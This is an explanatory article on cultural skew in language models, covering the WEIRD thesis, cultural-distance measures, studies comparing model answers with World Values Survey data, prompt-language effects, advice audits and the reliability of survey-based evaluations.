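# Cultural skew in the social know-how that language models absorb from text

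## Social know-how and how it differs between populations

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to produce text from a very large body of existing text. They also get most of their social know-how from it, such as how to soften a refusal, when to press a request, and what a late reply probably means. Cultural skew is a model's tendency to reflect the habits of some populations more than others in its answers and conduct. Some populations have written far more of the text than others, and this imbalance is the most commonly suspected cause.

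The right way to act in a social situation often depends on where it takes place. In much of the United States, a guest who wants the food a host offers says yes, and a host who hears "no, thank you" generally puts the dish away. In Iran, where a code of ritual courtesy called taarof shapes such exchanges, the guest usually declines at first and the host offers again. An American who accepts at once in Iran may therefore look greedy, and an Iranian who declines out of politeness in the United States may not get a second offer. Few hosts in either country could say exactly how many refusals are enough, or how they can hear that a particular refusal is sincere.

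### Tacit knowledge and tacit social strategy

The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi named this kind of knowledge "tacit knowledge." In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he observed that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't say how they did it. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to why it goes unspoken. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could explain but haven't, either because it is secret or because it never occurs to them that anyone needs telling. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living among its members. Collins's example is cycling in traffic, which requires a feel for how drivers in that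 city treat cyclists.

The food case is partly relational and partly collective. A traveller can learn from a guidebook to refuse food once or twice, but the tone in which a host stops insisting is much harder to describe in writing.

Tacit social strategy here means practical skill in influencing, reading and cooperating with others that people use without being able to fully state its rules. It differs from a stated norm, which people can recite when asked. "A guest should not be greedy" is good advice in both Tehran and Ohio, but a guest can't tell from it whether to accept the first plate offered. Values reported in surveys are even further removed from this skill. The World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated survey with national samples from dozens of countries, asks respondents how important family is in their lives. The answers may well correlate with a certain style of hospitality, but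 nobody could work out from them how often to offer the rice. Much of the research on language models and culture uses survey questions of this sort, so applying its findings to know-how requires an inference from attitudes, sometimes a large one.

### The WEIRD thesis

Psychological research is also skewed, because its subjects come mostly from Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic (WEIRD) societies. In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) asked how well these subjects represent humanity. They cite a count of leading journals in six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007, which found that 68% of subjects were in the United States and 96% were in Western industrialized countries, which hold 12% of the world's population. Jia (2026), in *Global minds and local contexts*, reports that the American share had barely changed, at 67%, in a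 recount of the same journals more than a decade later.

Henrich and colleagues gathered comparative studies of traits that researchers had largely assumed were the same everywhere, such as visual perception, fairness, moral reasoning and how people think of themselves. They left out personal values and personality because researchers already expect those to vary. Their evidence therefore comes mainly from experiments, whereas the case for calling language models WEIRD relies heavily on values surveys.

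Henrich and colleagues compared industrialized societies with small-scale ones, Western with non-Western industrialized societies, Americans with other Westerners, and college-educated Americans with other Americans. In each comparison, the people psychologists study most tended to fall at or near one end of the range. Henrich and colleagues concluded that WEIRD subjects are often outliers and may be among the worst populations for generalizing about humans. They took no position on the causes. They also expected a full accounting to reveal many similarities between populations, and they listed several, including the recognition of basic facial expressions.

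Several of the differences concern social life, including how readily people conform to a group. In the standard conformity experiment, a group of confederates gives a plainly wrong answer to an easy perceptual question, and the experimenter observes whether the real participant goes along. A meta-analysis of such studies in 17 societies found that the tendency to conform was weaker in Western societies than elsewhere. Other researchers found that, within the United States, it was weaker among people with a college education than among those without one.

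People in different populations also describe themselves differently. Asked to complete sentences about who they are, Australians, Americans and Swedes mostly name traits and attitudes, while Malaysians, Cook Islanders and the Maasai of East Africa more often name roles and relationships. Westerners also tend to rate themselves more generously. In one American study, 94% of professors judged themselves better than average, while East Asian participants often show no such bias and sometimes lean towards modesty. Someone who learned to present themselves from American cover letters will misjudge how a good job candidate sounds in Osaka.

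American workplaces stand out even among Western ones for their impersonal style, direct speech and discouragement of friendships at work. Henrich and colleagues mention non-Western populations whose members put more effort into avoiding friction in existing relationships than into finding new ones. They add that there is too little data to show where Westerners fall within the full human range in this respect. If the pattern holds, the familiar advice to drop a difficult friend and meet new people assumes a society where friends are fairly easy to replace.

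The 2010 review covers trust in strangers and loyalty to kin only briefly, mostly through bargaining games between anonymous partners, but later work filled the gap. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues summarize that work as showing that WEIRD populations are more trusting of strangers, less conforming, less deferential to authority and less loyal to their local groups. The difference in whom people trust may be the most consequential one for social strategy. Approaching a stranger with a clear offer can work where people trust strangers, but it may fail, however well worded, where they rely on relatives and long acquaintance. The competent move there is to get an introduction through relatives.

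### Cultural distance

Sorting the world into WEIRD and non-WEIRD gives no idea of how far apart two populations are. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, built a measure for that purpose. They borrowed the fixation index from population genetics, where it measures how far two populations differ in their gene variants. In place of genes they used WVS questions, and in place of gene variants they used the answers. For a single question:

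distance = (T − W) / T

T is the average difference between two people picked at random from the two populations combined. For a yes-or-no question, that is the chance that they give different answers. W is the same quantity for two people picked from the same population. Suppose a third of one population says yes and two thirds of another, equally large, says yes. Half of all the people say yes, so T is 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2. Within either population, W is 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The distance is (1/2 − 4/9) / (1/2) = 1/9, or about 0.11, which means that about 11% of the variation in answers lies between the two populations and the rest within them. The distance is 0 if half of each population says yes, and 1 if everyone in one says yes and everyone in the other says no.

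The overall cultural distance between two countries is the average over all the questions. Muthukrishna and colleagues used answers from 170,247 people in 80 countries, collected between 2005 and 2014. Some populations choose extreme answers more readily than others, so the researchers merged "very important" with "rather important" and counted only differences in direction, which makes their distances conservative. The table gives some of their results.

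| Country | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 | 0.135 |
| Singapore | 0.038 | 0.124 |
| Great Britain | 0.046 | 0.172 |
| India | 0.093 | 0.106 |
| Japan | 0.115 | 0.118 |
| Sweden | 0.115 | 0.186 |
| China | 0.150 | – |
| Vietnam | 0.182 | 0.057 |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 0.186 |

A value near 0.03 means the two populations answer in almost the same proportions. A value above 0.2 is large for this scale, on which every distance from the United States or China is below 0.3. Even then, most of the variation is between people in the same country. The scale is not linear, so 0.2 does not mean twice the difference of 0.1.

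The number also doesn't show in what direction a country differs from the United States. Sweden and Japan are equally far from the United States but are not alike. Sweden and Colombia are at similar distances from both the United States and China, yet the distance between them is 0.261. Sweden, which is WEIRD by any definition, is also further from the United States than India is. Distance from the United States can serve as a rough proxy for how un-WEIRD a country is, as its inventors suggest, but it measures only difference from Americans.

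Distances between countries computed from survey answers correlate to some extent with behaviour. In countries further from the United States on this measure, people donate less blood without pay (a correlation of −0.50 across 65 countries) and return lost wallets less often (about −0.5 across 33). Both are favours to strangers, though blood donation must also depend on clinics and public health campaigns. People in more distant countries also score higher on embeddedness (0.66 across 52 countries), a measure of how much they see themselves as part of a group.

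Distance from China predicts far fewer of these psychological and behavioural measures. Muthukrishna and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. Americans and similar populations may really be psychological outliers. Or Western researchers may have spent decades measuring traits that seemed odd to them. In that case, if psychology had developed in China, researchers would have picked other traits and found China at the extreme.

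### Criticism of the label

The most common complaint about the WEIRD label is that it lumps most of humanity together as non-Western. *Digital pathways beyond Western-centric participants* (Awad, 2025) advises researchers against conclusions that set the West against the rest. It adds that highly educated people in non-Western countries tend to resemble Westerners, so a sample from Lagos or Jakarta may not be very non-Western. The complaint is fair when the term is used loosely, but Henrich and colleagues had said in 2010 that their contrasts arranged the available data and did not describe a single scale. Measuring cultural distance also addresses much of the complaint, because it compares any two populations directly, including regions within a country. The average distance between regions is 0.01 within the United States, 0.05 within China and 0.11 within India.

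Other critics dispute the findings themselves. The first evidence presented in the 2010 review was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. In data from the 1960s, American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer before the two looked the same, while San foragers of the Kalahari showed no measurable illusion. The proposed explanation was that people who grow up among carpentered corners learn to see that way. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, dispute this account, partly because of inconsistencies in the old cross-cultural data. Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* explains that the illusion persists when the lines are curved and even when dots replace them, which is hard to explain with a theory about corners.

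That exchange has not settled whether culture affects vision. *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* reports results for the Coffer illusion, a pattern that people can see as rectangles or as circles. In the study, 97% of British and American participants saw only rectangles or saw rectangles first, while 96% of Himba participants from traditional villages in Namibia saw only circles or saw circles first. The findings on conformity and self-description come from separate experiments and do not depend on the Müller-Lyer results.

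Many Labs 2 produced a more worrying result. Laboratories in many countries repeated well-known psychology experiments and found little sign that the effects varied with culture. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* questions how strongly that null result counts against cultural differences, and re-analyses the data using each country's cultural distance from the United States. Awad's point about educated samples gives one reason for caution, since participants who resemble Westerners would hide a difference that exists in the wider population.

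The most important objection for social know-how is that people from different societies may interpret the same experiment differently. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes, but also weird experiments*, accept the case against narrow samples but doubt that the cross-cultural bargaining experiments reveal deep psychological differences. Participants must divide money with someone they know nothing about, without knowing whose money it is or whether it is a gift or a payment for taking part. People who hunt collectively may treat it as joint property, and people who farm alone may treat it as their own, though both have the same sense of fairness. These differences in interpretation are a serious confound for research on basic human motives. For research on tacit social strategy, they are closer to being the subject itself, because much of the skill is knowing what kind of situation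 one is in.

### How a language model comes by its habits

A language model acquires its habits in two stages, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it better predicts the next fragment of text in a very large corpus. Capturing regularities in how people quarrel helps the model predict how a quarrel in a novel or a forum thread continues, so it can pick up social know-how without anyone teaching it. The pretrained model continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. In post-training, developers teach it to do so by training it further on example conversations, people's ratings of its answers and other rewards. Atari and colleagues ask which humans wrote the pretraining text and which humans gave the feedback. After training, a user can prompt the model with instructions or background, which changes its output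 for that conversation only and leaves its internal numbers unchanged. The easiest way to move a model away from its habits is cultural prompting, in which the user tells it to answer as, or about, a person from a named society.

### Default answer, estimate and enactment

"The model is WEIRD" can mean quite different things, and the offer of food helps to separate them.

Suppose a user who names no country writes that a friend's mother has just offered them dinner, and asks what to say. If the model suggests a warm "yes, please", that is its default answer. No reply could be right everywhere, so a default can only be more or less typical of some population. A default that suits Americans will mislead a user in Tehran who doesn't mention their location. A prompt can also carry a cultural cue without naming a place, such as the language it is written in. Jia describes work in which GPT models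 gave more interdependent answers in Chinese than in English.

If the user asks what proportion of Iranians would expect a guest to turn down the first offer, the reply is an estimate of how people in a named society think or act, and researchers can check it by asking Iranians. A model can have a thoroughly American default and still estimate well, just as an American who has read about Iran can. Atari and colleagues tested a GPT model's default by putting WVS questions to it directly. They also asked it how "an average person" might describe themselves, which is close to an estimate although it names no society.

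Enactment is the model's own conduct under a society's norms. For example, a researcher might play a host in Tehran and offer rice to the model as a guest. The model has to refuse the first offer, graciously enough that the host will offer again, and then accept when an Iranian would find it natural. Only people who know the custom from the inside can judge whether it has done so. A foreign scholar may describe the exchange perfectly and still accept too soon, while a ten-year-old in Tehran can get it right without being able to explain how. A model may also know a custom without being able to follow it, so accurate estimates are weak evidence that it can behave accordingly.

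## Whose answers models give when no culture is named

Most of the evidence that language models are WEIRD concerns their default answers. Researchers give a model survey questions or psychological tasks, then check which human populations answer most like it.

### *Which Humans?*

In 2023, developers and psychologists often reported that language models performed like "humans". In *Which Humans?*, Atari and colleagues asked which humans these reports referred to. They took the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, conducted between 2017 and 2022, and kept 262 variables and the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. They then put the same questions to one of OpenAI's GPT models. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so they collected 1,000 answers to each question, about as many as a national sample provides.

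Across all the variables, the model's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, followed by Canada, Northern Ireland, New Zealand, Great Britain, Australia, Andorra, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest.

The study's best-known figure is a correlation of −.70 between a nation's resemblance to the model and its cultural distance from the United States. The model resembled a nation less the further that nation was culturally from the United States, and distance accounts for about half of the variation in resemblance. To measure each nation's resemblance, Atari and colleagues correlated the model's average answers with that nation's averages across the survey questions. They took the cultural distances from Muthukrishna and colleagues, whose published figures covered 49 of the nations. The −.70 comes from the survey answers,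 although the paper's abstract links it to performance on cognitive tasks.

The relationship held when the researchers allowed for the similarity of neighbouring countries, which can make a pattern like this look better supported than it is. Resemblance to the model also rose with income per person and the United Nations' Human Development Index (a correlation of .85 for each), and with the share of people who use the internet (.69). Rich countries also tend to have more schooling and more people online, so we can't tell from these correlations which trait matters. The correlations are at least as consistent with a model that answers like people in rich countries as with one that answers like Americans.

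### Close to WEIRD nations but unlike any nation

In a less often quoted part of the study, Atari and colleagues ran a principal component analysis, which finds sets of questions whose answers tend to vary together and gives every nation a score on each set. The model again fell near the WEIRD nations on the first two components, which together captured 34.3% of the variation, but on the third and fourth it was an outlier from all the human populations. Its answers are therefore closest to those of WEIRD nations, but they don't match those of any one nation.

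A model whose answers are an outlier among human populations can give misleading social advice to Americans as well as to other people. If it simply answered like an American, only other people would need to correct for its defaults. Making an outlier's answers less American would not necessarily bring them closer to anyone else's. Atari and colleagues suggested that the training developers use to prevent harmful output could make models less like people in general, because real populations do produce hateful and dangerous speech.

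### Sorting words and describing people

Atari and colleagues also gave the model two tasks that don't measure attitudes. In the triad task, a participant sees three items, such as shampoo, hair and beard, and picks the two that are most closely related. Psychologists call it analytic thinking to pair hair with beard, because both belong to the same category, and holistic thinking to pair hair with shampoo, because they are used together. People in WEIRD societies choose the analytic pair more often. The researchers queried the model 1,100 times with 20 of these triads and compared its choices with those of 31 human populations. Its choices were closest to those of people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

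The human participants did the task on a research website, except for the Mapuche, an Indigenous people of South America, whom researchers interviewed individually. Visitors to such a website are probably more educated than most people in their countries, which may have shifted the averages of poorer countries towards the WEIRD end. If so, the model is further from the general population of those countries than the comparison suggests.

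The other task adapted a sentence-completion test of self-description. The model had to list ten ways "an average person" might finish a sentence beginning "I am", and like WEIRD participants it mostly gave personal characteristics. The comparison is looser than it looks, because the human participants described themselves and the model described somebody else. But the model's version may be more relevant to social advice, because users constantly ask how "people" will take a late apology or a blunt email without saying which people they mean.

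The paper by Atari and colleagues came out as a working paper in September 2023, and Henrich's publications page lists it only as a preprint. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) comes closest to replicating it on other models. Zhou and colleagues put the same wave of the WVS to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, BLOOM and Qwen. Like Atari and colleagues, they collected many answers to each question, but they compared the full spread of answers rather than the averages. All five models' answers were closer to those of WEIRD countries than to those of other countries. The tendency was weakest in BLOOM, whose developers trained it on text in 46 languages.

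The two studies differ on how strongly the skew is tied to wealth. Zhou and colleagues ranked countries by their resemblance to each model and compared that ranking with rankings by other traits, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. For GPT-3.5, the correlation was 0.42 with political rights but only 0.17 with income per person. Atari and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 with income, which would normally correspond to about 0.65 on Kendall's scale. Both studies find a WEIRD skew, but which part of WEIRD it follows seems to depend on how one measures resemblance.

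### The Inglehart–Welzel map

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the World Values Survey (WVS) to develop a well-known cultural map of how national values differ. It places each country by its people's answers to ten questions about happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, political priorities and the qualities that children should learn.

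The horizontal axis runs from survival values to self-expression values. People at the survival end prioritize economic and physical security. Those at the self-expression end care more about well-being and the environment, and are more accepting of foreigners, gender equality and different sexual orientations. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values. Traditional societies put more weight on religion, authority and the conventional family, and are less accepting of divorce, abortion and euthanasia.

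Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) placed five GPT models on this map in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, published in PNAS Nexus in 2024. They used WVS and European Values Study data from 107 countries and territories and gave the models the same ten questions. They told each model to answer as "an average human being", and for every model except the oldest, GPT-3, they repeated the questions with nine rewordings of that instruction, such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen". They then averaged each model's results and measured the straight-line distance from that average to every country. These distances are in the map's units and are not comparable with the cultural distances of Muthukrishna and colleagues.

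| Model | Closest country | Distance | Distance from Jordan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden | 0.24 | 5.14 |
| GPT-4 | Australia | 0.86 | 4.19 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands | 0.21 | 4.34 |
| GPT-4o | Finland | 0.20 | 4.10 |

Jordan was the farthest country from all four models, and Libya, Tunisia and Ghana were also among the farthest. All five models leaned towards self-expression values. They varied much more in how secular their values were. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were more secular, while GPT-3 and GPT-4 were close to the world average.

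The United States is not among the three closest countries for any model in the table. The models' answers to these questions mostly resemble those of northern Europeans, whereas a GPT model came closest to Americans across the 262 variables in *Which Humans?*. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. The table uses only ten, so those on religion, abortion and national pride, where Americans differ sharply from Scandinavians, weigh heavily.

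The map's two axes capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers, so two populations can share a position and still differ in many other ways. A model could also appear beside Finland and be unlike any human population in a respect that the map leaves out. Atari and colleagues found their outlier on the third and fourth components, which a two-dimensional map doesn't show. The map is also a limited guide to social conduct. Of the ten questions, those on trust and respect for authority are the most closely related to how people deal with one another. Tao and colleagues themselves warn against assuming that a model's survey answers predict its behaviour in everyday use.

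Some open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also lean towards self-expression, like OpenAI's commercial models. Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the procedure on two versions of Llama, two of GPT-OSS and one of Gemma. When no country was named, all five fell close together towards the self-expression end. Their average distance from the world's countries ranged from 2.2 to 3.2, similar to the 2.4 to 3.4 that Tao and colleagues had found. All five come from American companies, so this result can't show whether models from elsewhere share the lean. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) places answers given as a "typical person" in the Catholic European part of the map. The countries closest to the models' answers therefore vary between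 studies, but they are Western in each.

### Prompts in Chinese and models from China

Lu, Song and Zhang tested whether a model's answers change with the language of the prompt (*Cultural Tendencies in Generative AI*, Nature Human Behaviour, 2025). They asked OpenAI's GPT and ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, the same questions in English and in Chinese.

MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* reports that two models gave more group-minded and more holistic answers in Chinese than in English. Some tasks measured whether a model put the individual or the group first. The models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group" and chose between pairs of circles whose degree of overlap represented closeness to family, friends or colleagues. Other tasks measured holistic thinking by asking the models to judge whether someone's behaviour came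 from their personality or their situation, solve logic puzzles and estimate how likely things were to change.

Lu and colleagues also asked GPT for advice on two slogans for an insurance advertisement, "your future, your peace of mind" and "your family's future, your promise". GPT favoured the first when asked in English and leaned towards the second when asked in Chinese. Someone who asks in only one language could not notice the difference.

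Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, doubt that the effect is general. They point out that the original study used only 4 to 12 items per task and tested two models. They wrote 30 to 60 items for each of four experiments and ran them on eight models, including newer versions of GPT and ERNIE. Prompt language had no overall effect in any experiment. It did affect a few models on particular tasks, including GPT in two experiments and ERNIE in one. ERNIE's answers also changed with language on the overlapping circles, as in the original study.

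Sun and Wang could not repeat the original study exactly, because Lu and colleagues had not released their items. They also made the models give reasons for every answer, which may change the answers. In one experiment, the instructions in both languages told the model to respond as an average Chinese person, so the choice of language could make little further difference. Their results are good evidence that writing in Chinese doesn't reliably make a model answer in a Chinese way, but they don't show that the original shifts were accidental.

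*Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports a larger effect in how models respond to a friend's distress. ChatGPT-4o recommended a therapist more strongly when the key message was in English (an average rating of 81.2) than when it was in Chinese (72.3). Its ratings of how depressed the friend was differed much less (68.2 and 66.7), so the language mainly affected how strongly it recommended professional help, which is a matter of social custom as much as of medicine.

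The evidence is also mixed on whether a model's answers reflect the culture of its developer's home country. Tan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AI models as cultural beings*, found that ChatGPT and Baidu's ErnieBot each largely reflected the culture of the country that produced it. Kan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, report that Western models prioritize autonomy and Chinese models prioritize harmony. But Sun and Wang found no overall difference between Chinese and Western models in any of their four experiments. A model's origin may be more apparent in how it ranks broad values than in how it judges a particular situation, but nobody has tested this directly.

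### Advice on personal dilemmas

People ask chatbots for family advice more often than they give them values surveys. In April 2026, *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) audited this kind of advice from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models received ten dilemmas, each ending "What should I do?" In one, the user's family is pressing them to marry someone they feel nothing for. In another, a new husband expects his wife to give up her career. In a third, an eldest child has a job offer abroad while ageing parents need support.

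The audit covered ten countries. For the United States, the prompts were in English and named no country. For each of the other nine, every dilemma came in three versions: in the local language, in the local language with the sentence "I am from" and the country's name, and in English with that sentence. This produced 840 answers, 540 of them to prompts that named the user's country. The audit therefore tests both the default answers and whether advice adapts once a user says where they live.

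Two other language models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, were told the user's country and rated the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The advice score is the average of their ratings. To measure opinion in that country, Jeripity Venkata matched each dilemma to one WVS question and rescaled the national average to run from 1 to 5. The gap is the advice score minus the survey score. For example, if the advice for an Indian wife scores 3.9 and the survey score for India is 2.08, the gap is +1.82.

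On average, the advice was more individualist than the survey scores, with a gap of +0.76. GPT-5.4 (+0.92) and Claude (+0.89) had similar gaps, and Gemini had a smaller one (+0.46). Nigeria had the largest gap of any country (+1.85), followed by India (+0.82). Only Japan had a negative gap (−0.43), which Jeripity Venkata attributes to an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as traditional and group-minded. The largest gaps by topic were for women's careers and arranged marriage, both around +1.8. The exception was a dilemma about a manager's bad decision, where all three models tended to advise caution and the gap was −0.26.

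These figures are much less reliable than they look. The two judges agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.575, and both may share the bias they were supposed to detect. No human raters checked them. Subtracting a survey score from a rating of advice assumes that a 3 means the same on both scales, which the audit doesn't establish. Germany, a WEIRD country, had a gap of +0.68, not far below India's. Either the models are more individualist than Germans too, or the ratings run higher than the survey scores. Across the ten countries, the audit found no statistically significant relationship between a country's survey score and the scores for the advice.

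The survey scores have problems of their own. Japan scores 5.00, the maximum, on four of the ten dilemmas, so no advice on those could count as more individualist than Japanese opinion. Much of the reversal may come from this ceiling. A national average can reach the end of a survey question's scale only if every respondent gives the same extreme answer, so the rescaling has probably stretched the differences between countries. The score for Indian views on women's careers is 2.08 in the audit's worked example but 1.00 in its table. Some questions also appear to be mislabeled. The audit uses question 45 for attitudes to divorce and question 71 for deference to authority, but in the WVS questionnaire question 45 asks about greater respect for authority and question 71 about confidence in the government. If the labels are wrong, the audit compared advice about marriage with opinions on unrelated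 subjects.

Nigeria's result has a further weakness because the study used English as the local language there. A third of the Nigerian prompts were therefore identical to the American ones and gave no hint of the user's country, so the models could not have adapted their advice.

The ratings of the advice don't depend on the survey. The judges gave the advice an average of about 4 out of 5 for individualism, and DeepSeek-V3 rated the advice's support for personal autonomy at about 4.6. The advice clearly leans toward individualism, although the wording of the dilemmas encourages this. The student whose parents chose the degree feels "suffocated every day", and the wife says she does not want to give up her career. An adviser in Lagos might well take their side too. Without advice from Nigerians or Indians on the same dilemmas, we can't tell how much of the lean is Western and how much is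 ordinary sympathy for the person asking.

The manager dilemma complicates that explanation. The user is again sure of being right and wants to act, but says that open objections are disrespectful in that workplace and could damage a career. The models followed this local rule, while in the family dilemmas they tended to put the user's wishes above equally explicit rules about duty and shame. They seem to have habits for particular situations, in which a boss's authority counts for more than a parent's, because a general preference for the individual would not produce that difference.

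The survey problem doesn't affect the comparison between languages either. When users had named their country, Claude's advice was slightly more collectivist in the local language than in English (by 0.14 points on the five-point scale), while Gemini's was more individualist by the same amount. GPT-5.4 showed no significant difference. These small, opposite shifts fit Sun and Wang's view that prompt language has no consistent cultural effect across models.

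### Whether less WEIRD answers would be better

Most of this research treats the skew as a defect. Zhou and colleagues tested that assumption by checking their five models' survey answers against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional charters, from South-East Asia, the Arab states and Africa. GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM decided by majority vote whether each answer violated any article of a charter. These verdicts matched those of human annotators for 91% of a sample of 150 answers.

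Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violated human rights. Their figures only partly support this. The table lists the models from most to least similar to Western countries.

| Model | Match with Western countries (Kendall) | Answers violating the Universal Declaration | Answers violating the South-East Asian declaration |
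|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6% | 14.2% |

The difference of 2 to 4 percentage points appears only when BLOOM and Qwen are compared with GPT-4. GPT-3.5, the most Western of the five models, violated the Universal Declaration about as often as Qwen did, and it violated the South-East Asian declaration more often than any other model. Five models are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in many ways besides their cultural lean. GPT-4 may have done best because it was the most capable, or because of how OpenAI trained it after its initial training on text.

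Some of the violations are also doubtful. The judges flagged GPT-4 for answering that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in elections. Preventing them violates a political right, but saying that it happens is a factual claim, which is true in some countries. Other cases are harder to dismiss. Llama-3 and BLOOM agreed that a man who cannot father children is not a real man, and GPT-3.5 and BLOOM agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is. Respondents in less WEIRD countries were more likely to agree with statements like these.

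Closeness to WEIRD answers is not a fault in itself, as individual questions show more clearly than the totals do. Asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, GPT-3.5 chose "never", as did 91% of New Zealanders but only 23% of people in Tajikistan. Few people would want a model to move towards the Tajik average on that question, so a developer who simply tried to minimize that closeness would make some answers worse.

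This defence of the skew applies much less to social know-how than to values. Human rights charters cover violence and discrimination, but not how many times a guest should refuse food or how directly to turn down a colleague's request. An American default on such matters has no moral advantage over an Iranian one. The marriage and career dilemmas fall in between. An adviser can defend a woman's right to keep her job and still know how a daughter-in-law in Lucknow would raise the subject without starting a family quarrel.

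## How far the survey results can be trusted

A model's questionnaire answers are good evidence of a cultural leaning only if they predict its later answers, its answers to related questions, and its behavior. Survey researchers rely on these links in people when they describe a population's values. For example, someone who tells an interviewer that family comes before career will probably give the same answer next week, is likely to hold related views on caring for parents, and may turn down a job abroad because of those views.

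For a survey to show a language model's cultural skew, the model's answers should not change much when the options are reordered or the instructions reworded. The answers must also generalize from one issue to another, because otherwise ten questions can't represent a culture. Finally, they must predict what the model does outside the questionnaire, for example when it gives advice. Psychologists call a measure reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it is supposed to, so a bathroom scale that always shows five kilos too many is reliable but not valid.

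### Changing how the question is asked

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested three assumptions behind cultural surveys of models: stability, generalization (which the paper calls extrapolability) and steerability. Steerability is the assumption that prompting can make a model take on the outlook of a named culture. The paper tested these assumptions on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

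To test how stable the models' answers were, Khan and colleagues put 180 opinion questions to each model and changed only the presentation. They listed the options either from "very important" down to "not at all important" or in reverse, and had the model reply with either a number or the full text of an option. They then compared the resulting shifts with the spread of human answers across 15 countries, which had a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The shifts were often larger than this, and reversing the options could change a model's answers by as much as a typical difference between countries.

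The researchers also looked for cultural preferences in a simulated hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote job application letters into pairs with opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated 600 pairs. Asking for reasons before the rating had a large effect on preferences between long-term and short-term outlooks (0.770) but almost none on preferences about hierarchy (0.015). Casting the model as a hiring manager, job applicant or career coach affected its preference between individualist and collectivist letters (0.293). These results are weaker evidence of instability than those from reversing the options, because an applicant and a hiring manager might reasonably prefer different letters.

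Whether the survey offers a neutral option can matter even more. Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between two countries and reported that it valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues found a similar ranking of countries when they offered no neutral answer, but when they added "no preference", GPT-4o chose it in 100% of comparisons. The experiment can't show whether the forced choice created the ranking or post-training taught the model a neutral reply that hides a real preference.

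Results also depend on how researchers get an answer from the model. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software running it can either always take the most likely word or pick one at random according to the probabilities. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared the two methods on 143 World Values Survey questions, using the average squared difference between a model's answers and a country's. With random picks, a small Mistral model that reasoned before answering was 0.022 from the United States, about as close as Western countries are to each other. When the software always took the most likely word, the same model, again reasoning first, was 0.188 away, nearly three times the distance between Germany and Iran (0.069).

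Some tests have had better results. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which models kept consistent values across paraphrases and translations, as well as studies in which they favoured whichever option was labelled "A" or agreed with both a statement and its opposite. Models tend to be less consistent on controversial topics, where countries differ most clearly on values surveys.

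### From one issue to another

Khan and colleagues tested whether results on a few cultural dimensions generalize to others. They had language models answer a 24-question survey as people from 65 countries. The survey, by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, scores countries on six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. The researchers grouped the countries using all six dimensions, then tried to recover the same groups from fewer. With only one or two dimensions, the match was little better than chance. The same was true of real human scores, so judging a culture by a few traits is a problem for people as well as language models.

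Libovický found a problem that does seem peculiar to models. People's opinions on different questions are linked. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured how much these links differ between populations. The distances between human populations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95, but the Mistral setup that best matched Americans' average answers was at 1.62, so its opinions did not go together as Americans' do. The comparison treats each run of the model as one respondent, which is debatable, but the result is a good reason not to infer a model's views on elderly parents from its views on divorce.

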